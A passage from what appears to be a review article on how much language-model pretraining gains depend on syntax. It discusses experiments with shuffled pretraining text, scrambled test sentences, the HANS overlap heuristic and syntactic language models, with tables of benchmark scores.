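| Parsing probe on newspaper text (UAS) | 86.99 | 85.62 | 79.43 | 80.07 |
| Probe for the depth of the syntax tree | 35.97 | 40.05 | 40.24 | 32.53 |
| Probe for swapped neighbouring words | 81.82 | 76.12 | 58.37 | 57.42 |
| Agreement in Wikipedia sentences | 91.17 | 66.93 | 58.96 | 65.36 |
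| Minimal pairs built from templates | 88.05 | 70.66 | 70.69 | 50.10 |

On the parsing probe, the models trained on runs of two, three or four words all scored within about two points of the natural model. With a stronger parser on top, the model trained on shuffled single words scored slightly higher than the natural model, at 95.90 against 95.42. This is probably because a probe can learn the task itself, a problem that Hewitt and Liang identified. The probe trained on nearly 40,000 sentences with annotated trees, and it scored 80 even on vectors from the frequency-only model, which was not trained on sentences, so it must be learning much of the grammar from the annotations.

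The agreement test involves no training, so the model can't learn the grammar from it. The test uses sentences that Tal Linzen and colleagues took from Wikipedia in 2016, each with at least one other noun between the subject and its verb, as in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. The researchers mask the verb and check whether the model gives the singular or the plural form a higher probability. They balanced the two forms, so guessing would score 50%. The natural model chose correctly 91.17% of the time and the single-word shuffled model 58.96%.

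The probabilities differ even more than the accuracies. In sentences with one intervening noun, the natural model gave the right form 25 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The single-word shuffled model's margin was 0.08 points, so its correct choices were nearly accidental. The two models scored about the same on only one agreement test, the nonsense sentences that Gulordava and colleagues designed. Both scored about 68, with large differences between runs.

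The shuffled models therefore lack much of the syntactic knowledge that an ordinary model has after pretraining. They still do nearly as well on GLUE, which is evidence that the scores depend little on the syntactic knowledge gained in pretraining.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. On newspaper sentences, the probe recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT but at most 9.3% from the single-word shuffled model. The probe's success with BERT falls steadily as the linked words get further apart, while with the shuffled model it is about equally poor at every distance.

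BERT isn't a fair comparison, because the shuffled model is a RoBERTa with different training, and Sinha and colleagues had released a natural-order RoBERTa that would have matched it. The score of 9.3 is also suspiciously low. A random tree scored about the same on sentences averaging 24 words in Zhang and Hashimoto's experiment, and Hewitt and Manning got 26.8 from vectors that contained no context. Since the score was equally low at every layer, the probe may have failed to train on these vectors. The result points in the same direction as the agreement test, but its size is doubtful.

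### How some word order survives the shuffle

In their 2022 reply, Ravishankar and colleagues argued that the shuffled models had more information about word order than intended. They froze the released models, gave them ordinary sentences, and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the natural model, 72% for the single-word shuffled model, and 50% for the model without position vectors.

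This test shows that the shuffled model retains information about word positions. It doesn't show that the model has learned the usual order of English words, because each token comes with a position vector that the network may just pass on. Ravishankar and colleagues found that nearby positions had similar vectors, as in ordinary models. The more interesting question is why training on text in random order taught the model to use positions in this organised way.

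Models pretrained on Sinha and colleagues' shuffled text still learn that neighbouring positions matter, partly because the words were shuffled before the tokeniser split them into pieces. *Preposterous* always becomes the same three tokens in the same order, wherever the shuffle puts it, so a model has to look at the positions right next to a piece to predict it. Short sentences also contribute, because they keep more of their original word pairs by chance.

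Ravishankar and colleagues tested the explanation with much smaller models, each trained for a day on 100,000 sentences. When they shuffled the pieces instead of the words, the position vectors were less regular, but some of the pattern remained. They traced what remained to sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences (*thank* in *thank you*, for example), so the words in a sentence partly indicate its length and therefore where it ends.

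One experiment used text generated from word frequencies alone. When every sentence drew its words from the same frequencies, the position vectors showed no pattern. When short and long sentences drew on different sets of words, a pattern appeared, even though the words within each sentence were in random order.

The released shuffled model also attends more to adjacent tokens than the model without position vectors does, even in its lowest layer. This may explain why its probe results look so good. Ravishankar and colleagues scored a probe separately by the distance between linked words, and the single-word shuffled model came closest to the natural one on links between neighbours. About half of the links in English text join neighbours, so a model that tends to attend to adjacent words can do well on average.

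The shuffled models could in principle have learned to undo the shuffle. Sinha and colleagues had used one random seed throughout, so any two sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way. They trained another model with varying seeds, and it scored no lower, with 89.50 on QNLI and 82.92 on MNLI, so reversing a fixed rearrangement doesn't explain the results.

The leak through word pieces is real, but its effect on task scores is unknown. Ravishankar and colleagues built their small models to study position vectors and didn't fine-tune them. Their reply weakens the claim that the shuffled models learned from co-occurrence alone, but it doesn't show that the models would have scored much worse on GLUE without the leak.

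### Tasks on which shuffling costs more

Ravishankar and colleagues also object to the choice of tasks. They fine-tuned the released models on SuperGLUE and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems like the one about Sid and Mark. The table gives accuracy or F1, depending on the task, and the share of the gain kept, calculated with the same formula as before.

| Task | What the model has to do | Natural order | Single words shuffled | Frequency only | Share kept (%) |
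|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | answer questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 89 |
| ReCoRD | fill a gap using a news article | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 71 |
| COPA | pick the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 65 |
| CommitmentBank | judge whether a writer holds a clause to be true | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 62 |
| WiC | decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 56 |
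| BoolQ | answer yes-or-no questions | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 52 |
| WinoGrande | decide what a pronoun or blank refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 36 |
| WSC | decide what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 | none |

Shuffling lowered scores by less than two points on MultiRC and COPA and by about eight on average on the other six tasks, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. The largest drop was 12.4 points, on ReCoRD, but the shuffled model still kept 71% of the gain from pretraining because that gain is more than 40 points. The drop on WinoGrande was only 7.2 points, but that was nearly two thirds of the 11-point gain. On WSC, the shuffled model scored below the frequency-only model.

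The pronoun tasks are the best case for the syntactic explanation, for the reasons the sentence about Sid and Mark illustrated. They also suggest that word order matters beyond immediate neighbours. When the shuffle left runs of four words intact, the share kept on WinoGrande rose from 36% to 70%.

Shares based on small gains are unreliable, however. Natural pretraining adds about 5.5 points on COPA and 8.4 on WSC, so a two-point change in any score would change the share substantially. The pronoun results also come from models that do poorly in general. The natural-order model scored 62.9 on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50, so there is little gain to explain. Stronger models score much further above chance on such tasks, and these experiments can't show how much of that gain depends on word order.

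*Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the released models on analogies such as *Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA*. On 4,815 of these, the shuffled models did about as well as the model trained on natural text, and some did slightly better. The frequency-only model also did about as well, even though its training text combined words at random, except for names such as *New York*, which Sinha and colleagues kept whole. The analogy test is therefore a poor measure of what models learn from co-occurrence, and the shuffled models' scores don't show that co-occurrence is enough to learn facts about the world.

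### Heavier masking makes word order matter more

How much word order a model learns may also depend on how many words pretraining hides. If pretraining hides *chef* and *onion* in *The chef chopped the onion*, a model without position vectors does the same computation on both mask symbols, so it has to make the same prediction for each. It can't put the cook before the verb and the food after it. If pretraining hides only *onion*, the model has one prediction to make, and *chef* and *chopped* are enough to suggest a food.

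Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, measured how much word order helps to predict missing words in an artificial language. They generated its sentences from a grammar with fixed probabilities, so they could calculate how likely each word was to fill a given blank. They calculated this once with the context's words in order and once with the same words as an unordered list. The two calculations gave similar probabilities when there was one blank, and the difference grew with the number of blanks.

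They then trained small three-layer versions of BERT, with and without position vectors, on 100,000 such sentences averaging 12.5 words. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Words hidden | With position vectors | Without position vectors |
|---|---|---|
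| 1 | 15.12 | 20.14 |
| 2 | 17.06 | 41.93 |
| 3 | 17.60 | 55.45 |
| 4 | 19.02 | 70.64 |
| 6 | 20.37 | 107.46 |

BERT's rate of 15% would hide about two words in a sentence of this length. Lasri and colleagues suggest that a higher rate might push models to learn more about structure, and they cite work in which hiding 40% of the tokens improved scores on later tasks. If so, the small losses from shuffled pretraining at the usual rate may understate what ordinary pretraining can teach about word order. The artificial language alone can't show whether this is true, because it has a fixed word order and none of the topics that let English words predict one another. The higher scores after heavier masking could also have other causes.

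The effect is large in real text. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a large RoBERTa on 128-token passages and got a perplexity of 4.06 with position vectors and 147.18 without them. If they hid the usual 15% of tokens, each passage had about 19 blanks that the model without position vectors couldn't tell apart. This fits Chang and Bergen's report that small masked models do about equally well with and without position vectors, particularly when few tokens are hidden.

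Next-word models hardly need position vectors. In the same study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.10 without them and 13.05 with them. Haviv and colleagues think this is because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network can compute a token's position from the number of those tokens. Lasri and colleagues point out that these models also predict only one word at a time.

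In the shuffling experiment, the control model without position vectors scored 63.35 on MNLI, lower than a model with random weights. This score probably understates the value of co-occurrence without order, because the model that read words shuffled across 512-token passages had the same information about which words occur together and scored 77.58. The control's low score seems to result mostly from its design, which makes its pretraining task nearly impossible.

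### Why the lost share doesn't measure the contribution of syntax

On MNLI, shuffling single words removed 24% of the gain over the frequency-only model. This figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much syntax contributes.

The true contribution of syntax could be larger because the shuffled models still have access to some of it. Shuffled text keeps agreement, prepositions, word endings and some local order, and the models learn more about word order during fine-tuning. Natural and shuffled models may also reach the same correct answer using different information. For example, a natural model might use word order to identify the chef as the one who did the chopping, while a shuffled model uses what chefs usually do. The shuffled model's score then shows that syntax wasn't needed, but the natural model may still have used it.

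A model might also guess the original order from the words alone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tests how often this is possible in English by having a language model search for the most probable arrangement of a given set of words. If it usually succeeds, word order rarely adds information to what the words already carry. Chang and Bergen summarise the finding as showing that language models can reconstruct shuffled text, though not with perfect accuracy. Sinha and colleagues reply that a model which does this is still relying on co-occurrence, because syntax concerns the actual order of a sentence, which may not be the most likely one, as in *Man bites dog*.

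Syntax could also contribute less than the lost share of the gain, because shuffling destroys fixed expressions and names as well as syntax. The two words of *hot dog* can end up apart in the sentence, and a model that can't learn the expression has lost vocabulary rather than grammar. Keeping runs of just two words intact recovered 80% of the loss on PAWS and 43% on QNLI, though these runs also preserve a lot of grammar, such as most articles next to their nouns.

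Next-word models provide similar evidence. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that shuffles which kept local order mostly intact removed little of the information a model could use from earlier text. Shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% of the information it could use from distant text. Some of the loss after shuffled pretraining may also come from the mismatch with ordinary fine-tuning sentences, which is unrelated to how much syntax a task needs.

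The hardest thing to separate from syntax is word meaning, because a model may learn some of the meaning from the syntax. Psychologists have proposed that children do this with verbs, a hypothesis called syntactic bootstrapping. *Think* and *want* don't refer to anything a child can see, but the kinds of clauses that follow them give a clue to what they mean. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested whether language models learn verbs in a similar way. They trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on about ten million tokens of speech addressed to children, in three versions:

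- Ordinary sentences, such as *you can eat your supper when it's cooked*.
- Sentences that kept their structure and main verb but had random nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other verbs, as in *you can eat your one when it's built*. This removes most of the information about which words go with *eat*.
- Sentences with their words in random order, produced with the shuffling program of Sinha's group.

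They tested the RoBERTa models by masking the main verb in almost 110,000 ordinary sentences and checking whether the original verb was the top prediction. For GPT-2, they compared each sentence's probability with that of versions containing a different, equally common verb. In both tests, the models trained on ordinary text did best and those trained on shuffled text did worst, so losing word order hurt more than losing the accompanying words.

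To test whether shuffling simply destroys more information of every kind, they repeated the experiment with nouns and got the opposite result. Models learned nouns worse from text with random accompanying words than from shuffled text. A general difference in difficulty can't produce opposite results for verbs and nouns, so verbs do seem to depend more on word order. Shuffling also lowered scores more for mental-state verbs (*think*, *want*, *know*) than for physical-action verbs (*push*, *eat*), by nine points versus five in GPT-2.

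The study has two main limitations. Predicting a missing verb isn't quite the same as knowing what it means. A model might choose *eat* over *sleep* because an object follows, in which case the test would partly measure grammar. The models also trained on far less text than BERT did, and Zhu and colleagues didn't fine-tune them on any task. With more text, co-occurrence might make up for some of what the models trained on shuffled text missed.

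If the finding holds at larger scale, shuffling takes away some knowledge of what verbs mean. Whether that counts as a contribution from syntax depends on whether one is asking about pretraining or about the fine-tuned model. Sentence structure in the training text would have helped the model learn a verb's meaning, but the fine-tuned model could then use that meaning to answer a question without parsing the sentence.

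## Do benchmark scores depend on syntax?

The fourth premise of the syntactic explanation is that benchmark scores depend on the model's use of syntax. Researchers have checked this by scrambling the test sentences and counting how many answers change, and by giving models more syntactic knowledge to see whether scores rise.

### Scrambling the test sentences

Shuffling the pretraining text changes what a model can learn, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (*Out of Order*, 2020) shuffled only the test examples. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on GLUE tasks as usual. For each model, they kept the examples it had answered correctly, balanced across labels, and shuffled one sentence in each. In QNLI, for instance, they shuffled the question but left the passage in order. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct, averaged over the three models.

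| Task | What they altered | Single words shuffled | Runs of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | the sentence | 50.69 | 56.36 | 71.75 |
| RTE | the sentence that may follow | 75.69 | 85.18 | 85.86 |
| QQP | the first question | 83.19 | 89.04 | 86.90 |
| MRPC | the first sentence | 83.89 | 89.38 | 96.51 |
| SST-2 | the review sentence | 84.04 | 90.56 | 97.78 |
| QNLI | the question | 89.42 | 95.32 | 94.31 |

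On CoLA, the models behaved as they should. Half the original sentences were ungrammatical, so a model that rejects every scrambled sentence scores 50%. On the other five tasks, most answers stayed the same after scrambling. Guessing would also score 50% on these tasks, so the models kept about half of their advantage over guessing on RTE and about four fifths of it on QNLI.

Swapping two nouns keeps a sentence grammatical but often changes what it asks. One passage in QNLI reports that a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme until 1969, and the question is how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. RoBERTa still judged that the passage held the answer, with 99% confidence, when the question became *How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?*

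Pham and colleagues also found that without word order, the models often rely on a single word to classify film reviews. They estimate that for at least 60% of SST-2 examples, the most influential word, such as *thrilling*, is enough to label the text. In QNLI, the models match words between the question and the passage. Fifteen of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads link similar words across the two texts, such as *manage* and *managed*, wherever they appear. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on 5,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

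Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, ran a harsher test on MNLI. They shuffled both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways, with no word keeping its original position. For pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly in their original order, it also gave the correct label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, where guessing would give about 33%. It labelled at least one of the 100 versions correctly for 98.7% of all pairs, but random guessing among the three labels would also do this for nearly every pair.

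The Transformers correctly labelled about 66% of the arrangements that kept the fewest of the original neighbouring word pairs, so retained neighbours can't explain this result. They did better when a scrambled word landed among the parts of speech that usually surround it, so some abstract information about local grammar seems to help them.

Comparison with older networks gives more support to the view that benchmark scores depend on syntax. InferSent, a recurrent network without masked pretraining, labelled 65.8% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, against 90.6% for RoBERTa-large. InferSent was less sensitive to word order: when it labelled a pair correctly, it kept that label for 84.2% of the scrambled arrangements. By a rough calculation from these figures, both models label about two thirds of scrambled pairs correctly, so RoBERTa's 25-point lead on ordinary sentences nearly disappears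 when the words are out of order.

The lead may come from using word order, or RoBERTa may do badly on scrambled sentences because they are unlike anything in its training. Word order in the fine-tuning examples, at least, explains little of the lead. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) found in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* that RoBERTa-base, after fine-tuning on shuffled MNLI pairs, reaches about 97% of its usual accuracy on ordinary ones, which is similar to what the shuffled-pretraining experiments found.

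### Does an unchanged answer mean the model ignores syntax?

People do poorly on scrambled pairs. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 of them, chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly, and the experts labelled 58% and 38% correctly. Gupta and colleagues damaged 450 inputs in various ways, including shuffling, and asked crowd workers to reconstruct them. The workers chose the correct label for 35% of these inputs, compared with 77% of undamaged ones.

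The gap between people and models shows that the models can use clues that people don't notice or don't trust, but not that the models ignore word order in ordinary sentences. The models had to choose a label for every input, and the most likely label for a scrambled pair is usually the one that fits the unscrambled pair. A model that parses well when it can and relies on the individual words when it can't would also give mostly the same answers after scrambling.

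Models can be trained to detect the damage. Gupta and colleagues trained models with an extra label, "invalid", for damaged examples. RoBERTa then recognised 97.1% of invalid MNLI inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by about two points. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs for which it labelled at least one scrambled arrangement correctly then fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 90.5% to 90.8%.

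This last result is the most relevant to the fourth premise. The model became far more sensitive to word order, but its MNLI score barely changed. Either the original model already used word order wherever it helps on MNLI, or word order rarely helps on MNLI.

### The word-overlap shortcut

Scrambled sentences are artificial, and no benchmark contains them. A stronger test uses ordinary sentences in which the words suggest one answer and the structure another. Sentence pairs that share most of their words may provide such a test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the second sentence of each MNLI pair with the words of the first in alphabetical order, RoBERTa labelled 90.5% of the pairs "follows".

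McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed that models trained on MNLI learn to assume that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This shortcut leads to the right answer when the models judge whether *The actor paid the judge* follows from *The judge was paid by the actor*, but to the wrong answer when the first sentence is *The actor was paid by the judge*.

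Training on MNLI does little to discourage this shortcut. The training set has 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in *I don't care* and *I care*, so a model can classify them correctly using another shortcut based on the word *not*.

To find out which rule the models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and fails in the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, such as a doctor paying an actor or an actor paying a doctor, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

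BERT reached about 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was nearly always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, BERT did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | BERT correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 |
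| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 |

The templates fall into three groups. BERT averaged 16% on pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, 4% on pairs in which it is an unbroken stretch of the first, and 16% on pairs in which it is a complete clause or phrase of the first. On a sample of HANS, linguists scored 97% and crowd workers 76%. The crowd workers did equally well whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer.

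Three networks without masked pretraining did worse than BERT on most of these pairs. One of them, SPINN, received a parse tree for every sentence and still scored below 11% on average in each group, so having the tree was not enough to make a network trained on MNLI use it. Another had no information about word order but scored 72.4 on MNLI, compared with 84.1 for BERT. A model can therefore achieve most of BERT's MNLI score by comparing words alone.

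HANS shows which shortcut BERT learned, but not how often BERT needs it on MNLI. The strict form of the shortcut applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training examples, about 0.6%. Many more pairs share most of their words, and a looser version might help on those, but the counts don't include them.

### Teaching BERT to use what it knows

BERT's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects is surprising, since it handles subject-verb agreement well. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations. BERT may lack the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it may have that knowledge but have learned nothing from MNLI about how syntax affects the answer. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it should need many examples of every construction. If it has the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should help with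 others too.

Min et al. (2020) swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, so that *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* became *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. They paired each original sentence with its swapped version and labeled the second as not following from the first. They then added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the MNLI training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set.

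With the largest set, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. (The 28% is higher than the 16% above because HANS results vary widely between training runs, and Min and colleagues averaged over 100 runs.) Adding 405 examples, about 0.1% of the training set, was enough to raise accuracy to 100% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects.

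The effect extended to constructions that weren't in the added examples. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with a phrase after the subject, such as *The judge behind the manager saw the doctors*, and from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses. Adding sentences with random word order and random labels had no effect, so the effect depended on the structure of the examples.

This is good evidence that pretraining gave BERT syntactic knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI left unused. But accuracy on passives reached only 13% with the added swaps, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent passives well enough for a few added examples to help. The added examples also made BERT somewhat worse where the shortcut gives the right answer.

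Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. McCoy and colleagues had found much the same. When they added 30,000 pairs modelled on HANS, BERT did very well on HANS, but its score on MNLI's test set only went from 84.1 to 84.4. So two versions of BERT can differ greatly in how well they tell subject from object when comparing sentences, yet score almost the same on MNLI. If syntax accounted for much of the 20-point pretraining gain on MNLI, we would expect their scores to differ more, unless BERT uses syntax mainly on pairs with little word overlap, which HANS doesn't contain.

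A model may also need a great deal of pretraining before it prefers a grammatical rule to a superficial one when its fine-tuning data fit both equally well. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) examined this by fine-tuning models on such data. For example, every label might match both whether the main verb ends in *-ing* and whether the sentence contains *the*. The paper then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagree to see which one they had learned.

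RoBERTa models pretrained on between one million and one billion words learned to represent the grammatical features with little data, but they usually followed the superficial rule. The public RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule with some regularity. The models in the shuffled pretraining experiments were pretrained on a tenth as much text as the public RoBERTa, so the one trained on unshuffled text may have relied less on syntax than the public model does. If so, shuffling would hurt the public model's performance more.

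### Adding syntax to a pretrained model

If benchmark scores depend on syntax and models have too little syntactic knowledge, adding more should raise scores. The easiest way to add some is to train the model on word order before it learns the task. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and then fine-tuned it as usual. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Over five runs, its average score rose from 72.20 to 73.21 on RTE and by 0.06 to 0.14 points on QQP, MRPC, QNLI and the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, but fell by 0.28 on SST-2. Pham and colleagues count this as an improvement on most tasks. Since RTE scores can vary by about three points between runs, even the largest of these gains may be noise.

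In 2020, Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues changed the pretraining itself through distillation, which trains one model to imitate the predictions of another. The teacher was a language model that builds a phrase tree as it produces a sentence. Such a model is hard to train on as much text as BERT. The researchers trained BERT both to recover each hidden word and to match the teacher's probabilities for it. This cut error rates by 2% to 21% on a range of tasks with structured answers, such as parsing and finding who did what to whom (a 21% cut lowers a 10% error rate to 7.9%). Results on GLUE were mixed.

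In 2021, Devendra Sachan and colleagues gave BERT dependency trees, either through a second network on top that passed information along the links of the tree or by building the tree into the attention layers. Both versions improved on strong earlier results at finding who did what to whom and at identifying relations between people, places and organisations. But the gains depended heavily on trees drawn by human annotators, which are rarely available in practice.

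Also in 2021, Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić trained Transformers as parsers on annotated trees before fine-tuning them on language understanding tasks. They found that the parser training had a very limited and inconsistent effect, both in English and when they transferred models to other languages.

### Why a missing improvement is hard to interpret

A result like that of Glavaš and Vulić has two possible explanations. The model may already have had the syntax it needed, so that training it as a parser taught it little that was useful, or the tasks may not need syntax. Only the first explanation is compatible with syntax being a major source of the pretraining gain.

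Other explanations are possible. The model may have gained syntax without learning how it applies to the task, as in the experiments of Min and colleagues. Or adding syntax may have introduced problems, such as parsing errors, that cancelled its benefit.

If adding syntax to a model doesn't improve its score on a task, the model may already have the syntax it needs, or the task may not need syntax. Removing syntax can help distinguish these explanations, because it will lower the score much more in the first case. On MNLI, shuffling the pretraining text reduced the gain from pretraining by 3.4 points out of about 20, and teaching BERT to use syntax on HANS-like pairs added 0.3 points. Both effects are small, which fits best with MNLI needing only a little syntax, although shuffling left some syntax in place.

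It also helps to measure syntax separately. If an addition raises a model's score on a grammar test, the model lacked some of what the addition offered. It is then harder to attribute flat task scores to syntax the model already knew.

### Trees against ordinary layers

Experiments that add a network on top of BERT need a further control, because extra layers can improve results by themselves. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, took apart the graph neural network, the kind of network that usually carries the trees in such experiments. One of its layers computes

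$$Q'=\text{ReLU}(\hat{A}QW+b)$$

Here $Q$ holds the word vectors, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $\hat{A}$ holds the links of the dependency tree, so multiplying by it mixes each word's vector with the vectors of the words linked to it. In *The chef chopped the onion*, the new vector for *chopped* includes parts of the vectors for *chef* and *onion*. Removing $\hat{A}$ leaves an ordinary layer that transforms each word's vector separately, without using the tree, while removing $W$, $b$ and ReLU leaves only the mixing along the tree.

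They placed each version on top of three frozen models and trained it on eight of the edge probing tasks, which range from parts of speech to relations such as cause and effect. The table gives the average F1 score without any addition and the change with each version.

| Model | No addition | Graph network | Ordinary layers only | Mixing along the tree only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.91 | +3.68 | +4.52 | −1.22 |
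| T5 (an encoder with a decoder) | 58.66 | +4.69 | +5.82 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B (a next-word model) | 58.84 | +1.84 | +3.06 | −5.47 |

The ordinary layers did better than the graph network with all three models, so the trees made the graph network worse. Even at naming the type of a dependency link, the ordinary layers improved BERT by 9.11 points, while the graph network improved it by 7.86. The trees did carry some useful information, since replacing them with random graphs lowered the scores further. They also seemed to help a little when the two phrases were more than 15 words apart.

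These results raise the possibility that some earlier gains from graph networks came from the extra layers. They are weaker evidence about benchmark scores, because the tasks were probes on frozen models and the trees came from an automatic parser. Edge probing also specifies which words to relate, which is a good part of the information a dependency tree could have provided.

### Models that write out their trees

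Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested at a much larger scale whether more syntax raises scores. Their models predict the next word, not masked words, so the results apply to BERT only by analogy. A syntactic language model learns to produce a sentence together with its phrase tree, written as extra tokens:

(S (NP The chef NP) (VP chopped (NP the onion NP) VP) S)

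S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. An automatic parser produces the trees for the training text and the test questions.

The study compares 12 configurations, one plain model and 11 that differ in how they write the tree or in whether the tree restricts attention. The researchers ran the full set only at 100 million parameters. They then scaled the two syntactic designs that had done best at summarising news articles to one billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. These two designs differ in whether they write each closing marker once or twice.

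Extra tokens also give a model extra steps of computation before each word. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained models on text with one or two meaningless "pause" tokens after every original token. Two pauses make the text about three times as long, roughly the length of the text with doubled closing markers. The table gives each billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 11 tasks, mostly questions about science, common sense and general knowledge, and its scores on two grammar tests, BLiMP and a set of syntactic generalisation tests.

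| Model | 11 tasks | BLiMP | Syntactic generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Trees, closing markers once | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Trees, closing markers twice | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The better syntactic model beat the plain one by 2.68 points, and the difference was statistically significant on five of the 11 tasks. But the model with two pauses, which received no syntax, came within 0.08 points of it. The tree model was significantly better on the yes-no questions of BoolQ, and the pause model was significantly better on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text. Without BoolQ, the pause model would have been slightly ahead. Extra computation can therefore match nearly all of the gain from trees, though the pauses may help for different reasons.

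The grammar scores make such results less ambiguous. Both tree models beat the plain model on both tests, so the plain model hadn't already learned all the syntax that the trees offered. The model with single closing markers did best on grammar but gained only 0.36 points on the tasks.

The contrast is sharper in the 500-million-parameter models, which trained on 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news. Trees with single closing markers raised the score on BLiMP, which tests grammatical judgement, from 72.31 to 82.76. But after fine-tuning, that model did only about as well as the plain model, scoring 70.05 against 70.54 on BoolQ and 23.57 against 23.11 on news summaries, which the study scores by their overlap with a reference summary.

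WinoGrande is the most interesting of the 11 tasks for the syntactic explanation, because shuffled pretraining removed nearly two thirds of the gain there. The better tree model scored 63.38 on it, clearly above the plain model's 58.17. The model with two pauses scored 62.59, well within the margin of error of the tree model's score.

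## Other explanations of the gains

Shuffling the words of the pretraining text removes only a small part of the pretraining gain. Unless the shuffled text kept most of the useful syntax, something other than syntax must explain much of the remaining gain. Researchers have proposed that pretraining gives a model practice at the later task, teaches it which words have similar meanings, gives further training a better starting point, makes the model less dependent on misleading words, or teaches it to track structure of any kind. Each idea predicts something that the syntactic explanation doesn't, but most are compatible with it.

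### Blanks that resemble the task

Some blanks are close to being questions from a later task. To fill the gap in *I ___ this film*, a model has to choose between words like *like* and *hate*, which is nearly the same as deciding whether a review is positive. The gap in *I like ___ film* offers no such practice. Zhang and Hashimoto call the first kind of blank cloze-like. It is a perfect practice question if the vocabulary contains a group of words $V_y$ for each label $y$ such that

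$$p(x_i\in V_y\mid X_{\setminus i})\approx p(y\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the text and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ hidden.

If practice explains the pretraining gain, a model that never has to predict the words that matter for a task should gain little on that task. The model should still gain a good deal if the syntactic explanation is right, because it can learn sentence structure from predicting any kind of masked word.

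Zhang and Hashimoto first tested an artificial case. They split the SST-2 film reviews in half and added the word *positive* or *negative* to the end of each review in one half. They pretrained small two-layer Transformers on that half, hiding the added word in some proportion of cases and a random word in the others, and fine-tuned them on the other half, which had no added words. Pretraining helped most when they always hid the added word. It helped less at 80%, and at 20% the model did little better than one without pretraining. When they never hid the added word, pretraining made the results worse. In ordinary text, blanks that give practice at the later task are presumably much rarer than one in five, so this practice alone should help very little.

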